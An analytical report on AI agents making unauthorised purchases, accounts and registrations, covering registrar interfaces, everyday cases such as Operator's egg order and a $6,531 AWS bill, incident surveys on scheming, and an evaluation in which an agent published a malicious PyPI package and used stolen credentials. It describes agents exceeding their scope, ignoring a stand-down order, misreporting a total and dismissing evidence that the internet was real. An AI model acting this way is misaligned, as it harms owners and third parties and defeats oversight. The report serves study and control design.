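# Unauthorised purchases, accounts and domain registrations by AI agents, and the controls that limit them

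## How an AI agent comes to register a domain

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Agents now write and publish software, shop and manage accounts for their owners, and some of that work costs money or puts something in the owner's name. Agents have bought goods, opened accounts, claimed names in public registries and run up bills without anyone's approval. Registering an internet domain is a useful first case because the order takes few steps, the charge is final, a named person is responsible for the result, and companies now sell domains through interfaces built with agents in mind.

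A domain is a name, such as example.com, that people type to reach a website or send mail. Every ending, such as .com or .dev, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the authoritative list of names under that ending. A customer registers a name through a company called a registrar and becomes the name's registrant. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars for generic endings and requires them to sign a standard contract. Country endings such as .uk have their own rules.

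### One order from start to finish

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and domain registrar, opened domain sales to agents with the announcement *Register domains wherever you build* (2026). The announcement includes a typical request, in which a developer halfway through a project tells the agent in the code editor: "Find me a good .dev domain for this project and register it." The request sets the agent's scope, meaning the actions, targets and amounts that the person responsible has authorised for a task. This scope is loose because it covers one .dev domain but does not specify the name, the price or the number of years.

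A language model produces only text, so it cannot order anything by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a single request to an outside program. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. The harness also gives the model its instructions and enforces any limits built into it. It can log a tool call, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review, so at every step below, the harness is the first place where an order can fail.

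The agent begins with a search. It sends the registrar a few words and receives candidate names with prices. In Cloudflare's example, "acme corp" yields acmecorp.com at $8.57 a year, acmecorp.dev at $10.11 and acmecorp.app at $11.00. The results come from stored data and may be out of date. Nobody has spent anything yet, but the agent already needs a credential: a password, key, token or card number that lets its holder act on an account. Cloudflare, in its guide to the interface, last updated on 16 September 2026, lists what must be in place before the first request:

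- an account identifier
- a token with write permission for the registrar service
- a billing profile with a valid default payment method
- a default registrant contact, together with the owner's acceptance of the domain registration agreement

The owner arranges these things once, on Cloudflare's website. If the token is invalid or lacks the permission, Cloudflare refuses the call.

The agent next checks the chosen name with a call that queries the registry and returns either the current price or the reason the name is not for sale. Somebody else may hold it, the registry may have frozen new registrations, or Cloudflare may not sell that ending through the interface. Premium names, for which the registry sets a higher price, also fail this check. The April announcement said they would be sold on explicit acknowledgement of the fee, but Cloudflare's *Create Registration*, the technical reference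 for the purchase call, now rules them out. An agent using this route therefore cannot pay a premium price for a name it mistook for an ordinary one.

The order then needs a registrant. Under ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), the contract between ICANN and its registrars, the holder of a name must be a person or a legal entity. An agent is neither, so the registration names someone else as the holder. The holder must give the registrar an accurate name, postal address, email address and telephone number, and correct them within seven days of any change. The holder also declares that, to the best of their knowledge, the registration infringes nobody's rights, and agrees to indemnify the registry against claims that arise from it. An owner whose agent has bought a name unasked has therefore made that declaration about a name they have never seen.

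Cloudflare fills in the account's default contact unless the request includes a different one, so an agent could in principle submit made-up details. ICANN's rules partly guard against this. As ICANN summarised them in 2015, a registrar must verify the email address or telephone number within 15 days of a registration, and the registrant has to respond. If the registrant doesn't, the registrar must verify the details by hand or suspend the domain. However, according to *Whois Data Verification*, a help page from the registrar platform LogicBoxes, this requirement applies only to registrations with an unverified email address. An agent that uses its owner's contact details, verified when the owner bought an earlier domain, may therefore trigger no verification message. The check was designed to catch false addresses, so it is a poor test of whether the owner wanted the domain.

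The agent's request contains no card number, because Cloudflare charges the account's default payment method. Cloudflare can refuse the request if the account has no such method or already owns the maximum of 500 domains, and the card issuer can decline the charge. An agent that filled an empty account with .dev names at $10.11 each would spend about $5,000 on the first year. Successful registrations are non-refundable, which is consistent with ICANN's contract with registrars. Under that contract, a registrar may activate a name only with reasonable assurance of payment, and a card charge counts as reasonable assurance if the obligation to pay becomes final on activation.

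In a browser, the contact form, the card form and the final button are separate obstacles. Through Cloudflare's interface they shrink to one request in which only the domain name is compulsory. Everything else has a default. The term is the shortest the registry allows, one year for most endings and two for .ai, although the agent may ask for up to ten. Automatic renewal is off, so an unwanted name lapses unless somebody opts in. (The sample response in the April announcement still had renewal switched on.)

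The owner should confirm the purchase just before the agent sends this request. In Cloudflare's example, the agent shows the price and buys the domain only after the developer says yes. This pause is an approval gate if the harness holds the action until a person or a separate checker accepts it. If the model is merely instructed to wait, the pause lasts only as long as the model follows that instruction. The registrar cannot make up for a missing gate, because the purchase request for an ordinary name does not have to include proof of approval or the price the owner saw.

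Once Cloudflare accepts the order, the order has to reach the registry. According to Namefi's *How AI Agents Buy Domains Without a Human (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells domains to agents, registrars send such requests through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol, and the registry then creates the record, typically within seconds. The registry can still reject the order. Cloudflare's reply may also report that the process has paused for an action only the user can take. Cloudflare's *Registrar Sandbox*, the reference for a sandbox version of the interface, tells callers to stop polling in that state and not to retry a failed order until the user has reviewed it. A careless retry cannot buy the same name twice, because a name can have only one registration, but that limit does not stop an agent from buying a second, different name.

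Finally, the agent configures the domain by adding DNS records that direct visitors to a server. This step may require a different permission from the purchase, and the owner can correct a wrong record later. The charge and the registration happen in the previous step, and they stand even if the domain never points to a server.

### What registrars changed in 2026

Programs were ordering domains long before language models could. The protocol that registrars use to communicate with registries dates from 2004. Registrars such as Namecheap and DNSimple have offered programmatic registration to resellers and developers for years, as the trade publication webhosting.today (2026) notes. *The State of Agentic Domain Management, 2026* (Bian, 2026), a survey published by Namefi, dates the turn towards agents to mid-2025, when the registrar Name.com released a new interface and began to present itself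 as a platform for AI. Namefi competes in this market, so its rankings of rivals deserve some caution, but the dates are easy to check.

Cloudflare's beta of 15 April 2026, which drew more attention, added registrar calls to a server that agents could already use to find and call the rest of Cloudflare's programming interface. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to external tools. An agent connected in March to deploy websites could therefore find a way to buy domains in April, although its owner had changed nothing. Whether the purchase would succeed depended on the permissions of the agent's token. A token limited to deployment would not allow it, but the agent could buy domains if its owner had given it a key to the whole account, which Cloudflare still accepts but advises against.

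Two weeks later, *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (Cloudflare, 2026) described a protocol that Cloudflare had designed with the payments company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe and starts a project. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, Cloudflare opens an account if the user has none, and the agent receives a token with which it can register a domain and publish a site. Stripe passes Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number, and by default it limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms, and must grant access if a Cloudflare account already exists. Otherwise the agent can create an account and put a site on a new domain without a human step. The April beta required the owner to prepare an account, a token, a payment method and a contact. Under the new protocol, a signed-in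 Stripe session with a payment method attached replaces most of that preparation.

In its announcement of 15 April, Cloudflare said that preventing unapproved purchases is "the responsibility of the human" who designs the flow, and that a well-designed flow should confirm the name and price with the user before the purchase call. Namefi attributes the statement about responsibility to Cloudflare's documentation, but it comes from the announcement. The documentation includes an instruction to "always confirm the domain name and price" before the call, and notes telling agents to show the user the price the check returned.

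Reading these notes probably makes a model ask more often, though nobody seems to have published a measurement. But the notes are only text, and Cloudflare will complete a purchase for an agent that has ignored them or never read them. webhosting.today noted in April that the announcement described neither spending limits for individual agents nor an approval process on Cloudflare's side. In July, Bian found no documented spending cap enforced by the interface at Cloudflare, Name.com or Namefi itself. The Stripe route does have a monthly limit, which Stripe sets.

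GoDaddy built more of the procedure into its interface. *Introducing the GoDaddy Developer Platform*, Guntupalli's announcement of the beta, includes a sample order dated July 2026. It describes tokens that an owner can restrict to reading, configuring names or buying them. This is least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The owner can also revoke one token without affecting the others. A purchase takes two calls. The first returns a quote that fixes the price for about ten minutes, and the second executes that quote, so the charge matches the price the agent received.

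The second call must also carry a record of consent, which in the sample request consists of a time and the type of agreement accepted. A program can write both, so the record doesn't prove that a person approved the registration, although Guntupalli presents it as tying every registration to a real human approval. Guntupalli acknowledges this by warning that the values should reflect a real acceptance and "not hardcoded placeholders from an automation script". The record will later show what consent the agent's software reported and when. At the moment of purchase, it stops only callers that leave it out. The owner can get firmer protection by withholding purchase permission from the token altogether.

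### Ability, credentials and authority

To register a domain, an AI agent needs a suitable interface, a harness that offers the tool, and a model competent to use it. It also needs a credential that the registrar accepts. The agent should also have authority, which only the person responsible can give. Registrars check the credential but cannot directly check authority, because a valid token looks the same whether or not its owner wanted the domain.

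Any one of the conditions can be missing while the others hold. A developer may authorise the purchase of a .inc name and supply a valid token, but the order will still fail because Cloudflare does not sell .inc through this interface. It is more troublesome when an agent has the ability and a working credential but lacks authority. An unauthorised acquisition occurs when such an agent obtains an account, name, service, computing power or goods that its scope did not cover. Four invented examples show what this definition includes and excludes.

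1. An owner asks for one .dev name at no more than $15 a year. The agent registers acmecorp.dev for $10.11. The purchase is authorised, even if the owner later dislikes the name.
2. The owner makes the same request. The agent registers acmecorp.dev and then also takes the .com and .app versions, to keep them from imitators. Every call succeeds and the extra cost is under $20. Both extra names are unauthorised acquisitions, however sensible the reason.
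3. An owner asks an agent to publish a site at an address she already has. The agent tries to buy a new domain, and Cloudflare refuses because the token lacks the permission. The agent has gone beyond its scope but obtained nothing. This is an attempt, and the owner would want to know of it.
4. An agent working on the same site cannot find a service it needs, so it opens a free account with another company in the owner's name. No money changes hands. It is still an unauthorised acquisition, because the owner now has an account, and probably a contract, that she did not agree to.

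Real instructions are seldom as clear as these. An owner who tells an agent to do whatever the site needs to go live has arguably authorised it to register a domain, though arguably not for ten years. Cloudflare's sample request for "a good .dev domain" has the same weakness, since it sets no spending limit. Some disputes about unauthorised purchases will be about what the owner meant, and reading the agent's log will not settle them if the instruction was vague. The definition works best when the owner has written down which names the agent may register, how many, and the highest acceptable price.

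In the second and fourth examples, the agent exceeds its scope with no outsider involved, either because it misread the task or because it took a step nobody asked for while trying to finish it. An attacker can cause the same purchase through prompt injection, which is planting text in a web page or an email that the agent reads. Prompt injection needs its own countermeasures, such as keeping untrusted text away from an agent that can pay, because the attacker adapts to each defence. From here on, "unauthorised acquisition" refers only to cases in which no attacker steered the agent.

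### Whether an agent has registered a domain without sanction

As of October 2026, there is no known first-hand account of an AI agent registering an internet domain outside its instructions. In the nearest documented case, an agent under test obtained an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python software packages, and claimed a package name. Unlike a domain, a package name costs nothing, does not come from a registrar and is not covered by an ICANN contract.

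Both webhosting.today and Bian quote an analysis from CircleID, an industry site, that says agents increasingly act as resellers that check, register and configure domains "without human intervention". The phrase describes purchases that no person approved one by one. An owner who has told an agent to buy names on its own judgement, within a budget, has authorised those purchases, and the quoted passage does not mention agents that lacked such permission. The word "increasingly" is also hard to support, because Bian found that none of the registries and registrars in the survey publishes separate counts of registrations by agents and by people.

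How much weight should the absence of a case carry? Not a great deal, I would suggest to anyone inclined to find it reassuring.

 

The interfaces are new, and webhosting.today observed that domains bought by agents are held in the same account as those bought by people, with nothing to distinguish them unless the owner labels them. An owner who finds an unexpected ten-dollar domain on a bill may assume a colleague bought it, and has little reason to publish the discovery. Laboratories that test agents keep fuller logs, so a first-hand case would most likely appear in an incident report or a system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model. To be convincing, it would need the registrar's record of the order, the agent's log of the call that placed it, and the agent's instructions at the time.

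ICANN's rules would not reveal such cases either. Since April 2024, the accreditation agreement has required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse of the domain name system (ICANN, 2024). This duty concerns harmful uses of a domain name. A registrar would have no reason to investigate if an agent bought a domain without being asked, used accurate contact details and a valid card, and then pointed the domain at its owner's harmless website.

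## Purchases, accounts and upgrades made by agents in everyday use

Agents in ordinary use have bought groceries, run up a server bill and installed software without their owners' agreement. None of the cases below involves a domain registration. The best documented cases come with a receipt or a command log. Others are known only from a news report that repeats another, and they deserve less weight.

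### Operator and the $31 eggs

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator was an early agent that used its own web browser, moving a cursor and clicking much as a person would. OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Fowler described the episode in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025).

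Operator needed to be logged in to grocery delivery sites to see prices. OpenAI had designed it to pause when a site asked for a password, hand the browser to the user and stop recording until the login was complete. This kept Fowler's password private but didn't limit what the agent could do afterwards. Operator then had access to the rest of his account, including his saved payment cards, which he didn't think about at the time.

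Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card's app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had picked a dozen eggs at $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price, and added $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase in its own window afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

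Fowler's remark about adding eggs arguably allowed Operator to fill a basket on Mercato, but not to pay for one, let alone on another site. OpenAI's rule required Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, and the company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

OpenAI also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's missing confirmation was not the only one. It had begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving the detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user. The second change still relies on the software to recognise ambiguity. OpenAI's statement included no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much either change helped.

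Requiring approval for every checkout would have prevented the purchase, as would a grocery account with no saved card. A confirmation message written by the agent would have been a weaker protection, since the agent might well have asked Fowler to approve $19.68.

Fowler also asked Operator that week to look for a cheaper plan in his Comcast internet account. Operator misread a saving of $13 a month as a price of $13 a month. After Fowler asked for the full cost, it gave the right total and pointed out that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. It didn't change the plan. Operator was logged in to an account and asked to find something cheaper in both cases, but it reported back in this one and spent money in the other, so the wording of the request can't be the whole explanation.

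The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists the egg purchase, under the title *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*. The entry dates the incident to 7 February 2025 and cites only Fowler's article, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### The $6,531 server bill

On 9 May 2026, a user called JertLinc3522 posted a request to the administrators of DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the routing and naming systems that the internet depends on. The user claimed to be a friendly AI agent whose owner had asked it to join and index the network. Lan Tian (2026) describes what followed from the members' point of view in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

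The agent asked the administrators to create its registry entries. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared folders in which DN42 handles registrations. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. AWS rents out computing power and bills by usage. The members told the agent to read the registration guide. It replied that it could not write code in repositories without its user's explicit permission, and the members told it to ask for that permission.

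The agent later submitted a request to join the registry. It also set up servers on AWS. Its owner shut it down after 24 hours and was left with a bill of $6,531.30. If the whole bill built up in those 24 hours, the agent spent an average of about $272 an hour.

Whether this was an unauthorised acquisition depends on instructions that only the owner has seen in full. The owner had asked for an index and supplied the AWS key, so the agent was clearly allowed to rent some computing power. It is hard to believe that the owner meant to allow $6,531 of it, but an owner who names no limit leaves the agent to infer one. The job didn't supply a limit either, because an agent could keep renting servers and still have almost all of the work left to do. Lan Tian's account includes a calculation of how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of private internet addresses. The block contains 2^120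 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36, and scanning all of them at a billion a second would take roughly 4 × 10^19 years.

The members may have made things worse. Lan Tian also recounts that they tried to gaslight the agent, waste its outgoing AWS traffic and trap it in "tarpits", which feed endless material to automated readers. Any resulting charges would fall outside this report's definition of unauthorised acquisition, because outsiders were steering the agent by then.

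Some of the facts are also uncertain. One member thought the first message did not sound much like an agent and suspected a scam. Lan Tian could read the agent's public messages directly, but the AWS account belonged to someone else, so the reported size of the bill presumably comes from what the account's owner disclosed.

The agent's restrictions were in the wrong place. An instruction stopped it, at least at first, from writing a short registration file that would have cost nothing, but it could use the servers as it chose. The expiry date on the AWS key limited how long the agent could spend money but not how fast. It may also have added urgency, since the agent gave it as the reason for its deadline. The owner needed either a hard cap, which makes payments or requests fail beyond a limit, or a key that could start only a few small servers.

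Lan Tian mentions another agent that had asked to join DN42 about two months earlier, on its owner's instructions. The agent submitted a correct registration, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table. Its owner had authorised the registration, which shows that an agent's registration can look odd without being unauthorised.

### "Continue" and 107 directories

The fullest record of an agent exceeding its scope in daily use comes from a university research lab. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from command history, configuration files and messages. The lab ran six agents. The main one, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any command on the lab's machine. A second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

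Six hours before the incident, the head of the lab asked both agents about a command-line tool for developers. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then messaged the main agent to hold off on installing it, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

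Later the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked, "Any insights from today?" The main agent replied that the lab's setup had a configuration problem, which was true, and presented the tool as the solution. The head of the lab answered "continué", which in his bilingual usage meant "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started in the same turn, without waiting for an answer. It then made five attempts, each more far-reaching than the one before:

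1. It ran an installer for the current project, which stopped at a prompt that needed a person's answer.
2. It ran the installer again with an option that answers yes automatically. This installed 107 skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and overwrote the registry of the lab's existing skills.
3. It installed a package for the whole machine.
4. It tried to set up the tool's authentication, which failed because the system could not find the program.
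5. It tried to install a system package with administrator rights, and the machine refused permission.

The head of the lab noticed about twelve minutes after the exchange began, asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop, which it did. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but nobody found the 107 directories and the damaged registry until a forensic review days later.

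A single command installed all 107 directories, so the figure reflects the size of the collection the agent downloaded from, not how many times it chose to install something. The paper reports no bill. The damage was the clean-up and a registry that no longer listed any of the lab's 17 original skills. The last two attempts are more worrying than the directories. The agent had no access to the lab's email, calendar or cloud services, but Cuadros and Maiga judge that the next steps would probably have led to credentials for all of them.

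Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for cases in which ordinary content, written for people and with no intent to manipulate, precedes an unauthorised action. The thread described the tool as easy to install and already popular, and they suggest that such language led the agent to give more weight to its general instruction to be resourceful than to the specific order to stand down. That may be right, but this case can't establish it, because the agent had been keen on the tool six hours earlier, before it saw the thread. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that they cannot isolate the thread as the cause, and they treat the agent's later explanation of its behaviour as a self-report, not as evidence of what went on inside the model.

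It is clearer that no limit was enforced. The lab had no policy on installing software, and nothing monitored or held the agent's commands. Under the written guidelines, the agent was supposed to ask about anything uncertain, but also to try to work things out before asking. The order to stand down existed only as a message. If the harness had turned that order into a rule that blocked the installation, or had held all installations for approval, the meaning of "continué" would not have mattered. But the same agent had worked for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident in its logs, so an owner who judged the setup by its record would have thought it safe.

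### Cases with thinner evidence

The largest sum in any of these reports is a $30,000 fee for a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which relays a New York Times story, a startup founder named Sebastian Heyneman told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity there, and it secured one at that price, which he couldn't afford. CBS News does not say whether he had given the agent a budget, how it made the commitment or whether anyone paid. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet supplied the agent, said that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. The obvious control is a maximum price, but it would have to cover promises as well as payments, because a card limit would not stop an agent from accepting a slot by email.

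Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*, which relays a report by the broadcaster ABC, describes an incident in Melbourne. A man named Andrew asked an agent, running on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking interface lacked basic authorisation checks, and it booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the booking of the person in first place, which made Andrew third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

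The gym is mostly to blame for that cancellation, because its system should not have let one customer cancel another's place. Andrew could have prevented it only by using a harness that held cancellations for his approval, and few people booking a gym class would think to do that.

A more recent incident involved a sale, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised acquisition. In September 2026 Matt Robb let Meta's Muse handle an online listing for a keyboard. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026), citing his posts, reports that Muse agreed to sell it for $10, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without asking him. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left a bad review. Robb then told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without his explicit confirmation. Operator was already under a similar rule from OpenAI when it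 bought the eggs.

In another story, a coding agent gave itself a paid subscription by editing a production database, the live database behind a working service. The story should be treated as an allegation unless it comes with the agent's instructions and a log of the command. A developer who had asked the agent to test the paid features might have authorised the change. If the story is accurate, a spending limit would not have helped, because the agent would have edited a record instead of paying. To prevent the change, the owner would have had to deny the agent write access to that database.

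### How researchers have collected incidents

Two groups of researchers have gathered incidents in bulk. Their totals are almost identical, at 698 and 695, but they counted different things.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. They collected posts that combined terms for AI with terms for scheming and included an image or a link to a shared conversation, which gave them more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. After a first screening, they scored the remaining reports out of nine for evidence, kept those with at least five points and merged reports of the same event.

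The 698 remaining incidents include both scheming and what the study calls scheming-related behaviour, such as an agent openly doing something its user did not want. In the study's list of behaviours, the closest entry to unauthorised acquisition is attempts to acquire excessive or prohibited resources. The list also covers lying to users and deliberately underperforming on tests, so 698 is not a count of unauthorised purchases or accounts.

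The evidence in the collection also varies in quality. A shared link opens the conversation on the provider's own site, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider such links impossible to fake. A screenshot can show an agent working on a command line, which a shared conversation can't, but it is easier to crop or fake.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from two existing catalogues, the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. The Carnegie Mellon University team copied both on 17 June 2026, when the catalogues held 3,754 records in total. The team searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the 950 remaining candidates against their sources and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual failure,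 or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

The study also checked a random sample of 280 records that its search had passed over, and 23 of them belonged in the collection. If the other passed-over records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents and caught roughly three-quarters of those in the two catalogues. None of the 23 required a new category, so the omissions seem to affect the counts more than the list of failures.

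The team sorted the 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One of them, "boundary violation", covers agents that go beyond what their users understood they had delegated, and the Operator purchase would easily fit this category. But the paper's examples cover a broad range of behaviour. They include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could not make purchases, declaring its love for a journalist in 2023.

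Each incident also has a level of autonomy, which is low if the user took part in every contribution the agent made and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels. The high level covers both agents whose users approve each proposal and agents whose users are away, so comparing the two levels does not show whether approval prevents unauthorised purchases.

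The taxonomy's fractions are shares of recorded failures, not failure rates, because the catalogues do not count the tasks that went well. Agents with high autonomy could account for most of the recorded failures and still fail less often per task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 recorded failures involved high autonomy, and that those agents had carried out 90,000 tasks while low-autonomy agents had carried out 10,000. The failure rate would be about 0.7 per thousand tasks for high autonomy and 4 per thousand for low autonomy.

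### Why online reports cannot give a rate

*Scheming in the wild* reports that the number of incidents per month rose by a factor of 4.9 between the first month and the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make this comparison because a rise in incidents might only reflect growing interest in the subject. The comparison makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that agents misbehaved more often per task.

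An incident enters the count only if an agent carries out a task, something goes wrong, the owner notices and posts the evidence, and the researchers' search finds and accepts the post. The monthly total is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the probability of each later step, but researchers can see only the total. If people gave agents twice as many tasks, owners became 1.5 times as likely to post what went wrong, and their posts became 1.63 times as likely to contain a usable screenshot, the total would be 4.9 times as high even if agents were exactly as reliable as before. The true rate could also have risen by a factor of more than 4.9 if owners had grown tired of posting about failures.

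Dividing 698 incidents by 183,000 transcripts gives about 0.4%, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because the transcripts came from a search for posts about AI misbehaviour, not from a sample of what agents do. Different search terms would change the percentage even if the agents behaved the same way.

Small acquisitions are probably among the least visible. Fowler learned of the eggs from a card alert, and the public learned of them because he writes for a newspaper. An owner whose agent opens a free account may never get a message about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that catalogues built on news stories favour incidents that are novel or emotional or that cause measurable harm, and a free account is none of these. Incidents can also surface through posts on X, but only if a user notices the problem and cares enough to share it.

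A company that runs agents could use its own logs to estimate how often they make purchases or open accounts without authorisation. It would need to count the tasks in which an agent could have done either, then compare the agent's actions with its instructions in a random sample of those tasks. The comparison would be laborious, and vague instructions would leave some cases undecided, but it would be far more informative than collecting more posts about such incidents.

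### What the cases have in common

Any pattern is tentative because there are so few detailed cases, all known because somebody noticed them. Still, three patterns recur often enough to be worth designing controls against.

The first is that an agent may treat a request for information as an instruction to act. Fowler asked for the cheapest eggs, Andrew asked whether he could move up a waiting list, and the head of the lab asked for insights. A human assistant might also have misread one of these requests, but would probably have checked before paying or cancelling a stranger's booking. The agents had the same access for looking and acting, so no technical barrier stopped them from acting on a misreading. Operator, for example, could place the order through the same Instacart login it used to see the prices. Where a service offers read-only access, an owner who wants only an answer can avoid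 the problem by granting only that.

Agents also acquire things to get past an obstacle. In the lab, the agent followed each failed command with one that had wider reach, and never reconsidered whether it should install anything. The egg purchase is a less clear example. Operator moved to Instacart just after encountering Mercato's minimum order, but Fowler could not work out why it completed the purchase there. The DN42 agent is a partial counterexample. When it could not register by itself, it asked the administrators for help and cited the need for its owner's permission. Its instructions covered that obstacle, but they should have been equally clear about servers.

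Finally, the agents already had the access they needed, because the access their owners had given them for one purpose also covered others. Operator had a saved card, the DN42 agent had an AWS key and the lab's agent had a command line. Wang and colleagues cite a case at Amazon in which a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

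The lab's agent met three barriers during the installation. It ignored the order to stand down and got past the installer's prompt with an option that anyone can use. It could not get past the third barrier, the need for administrator rights on the machine, which was the only one that did not depend on its cooperation.

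## Accounts and names obtained during tests that reached the internet

AI developers and government institutes test whether agents can carry out cyberattacks, and they log every command along with the model's written reasoning. In 2026 several of these tests reached the internet, where the agents opened accounts, claimed a name in a public registry and used other people's credentials. These cases are much better documented than most cases involving ordinary users because of the logs, but they are also less typical because the testers had asked the agents to break into something.

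### A package name on PyPI

The best documented case began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, that the tester has hidden there. Anthropic ran the exercise in an environment that its partner Irregular had built. The prompt told the model that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact, the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The main sources are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and its much longer reassessment (9 September 2026).

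The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to approved organisations. The agent was attacking a fictional company, and found instructions in its files telling new developers to install a particular Python package. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, had no package with that name. If the agent published one, the fictional company's machines would download and run it, and the agent could use it to steal their credentials. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, which would have harmed nobody in a sealed network.

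To publish on PyPI, the agent needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The agent could not find a free number, so it tried to get money to pay for one. It tried credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. It also entered a card number that developers use for testing on a checkout page that it described in its reasoning as simulated. None of this worked. It then found another email provider, opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package.

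Anthropic numbered the agent's actions from 0 to 1,881. The agent settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, tried email providers until about action 300, and spent roughly the next 260 actions on phone numbers and money. It published the package at around action 1,400. A harness that paused every request to open an account would have had many chances to stop the agent.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials during the installation, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

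The email account, the PyPI account, the package name and the stolen credentials were all unauthorised acquisitions. Anthropic hadn't forbidden any of them, since its prompt set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, but a tester who believes a network is sealed has not authorised accounts outside it. The failed search for money counts only as an attempt. A spending limit would have made no difference because everything the agent obtained was free. PyPI gave the package name to the first account that asked for it, much as a registrar would with a domain, and a real company in the same position could have claimed the name first.

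### Whether the model took the internet for real

Early in the run, at action 81, the agent noted in its reasoning that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it acknowledged that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

The agent gave two reasons for thinking its environment was staged. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), and the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. When security scanners began installing the package, the agent described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

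In July Anthropic accepted this reasoning as an account of what the model believed. In September, after several experiments had changed its view, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

For one of them, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the log. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the original run, the agent's reasoning clearly identified such evidence in only three cases, about 1%. Part of this gap is excusable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question while the agent was busy with its task, and in 27% of cases the agent's reasoning didn't address the matter. In the other 72%, the reasoning described the results as part of the simulation, which is harder to excuse.

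Anthropic also replayed the model from chosen points in the log, changing what it could see. In replays from just before the model committed to the upload, stronger evidence of a real network raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Its behaviour changed only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. It then never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

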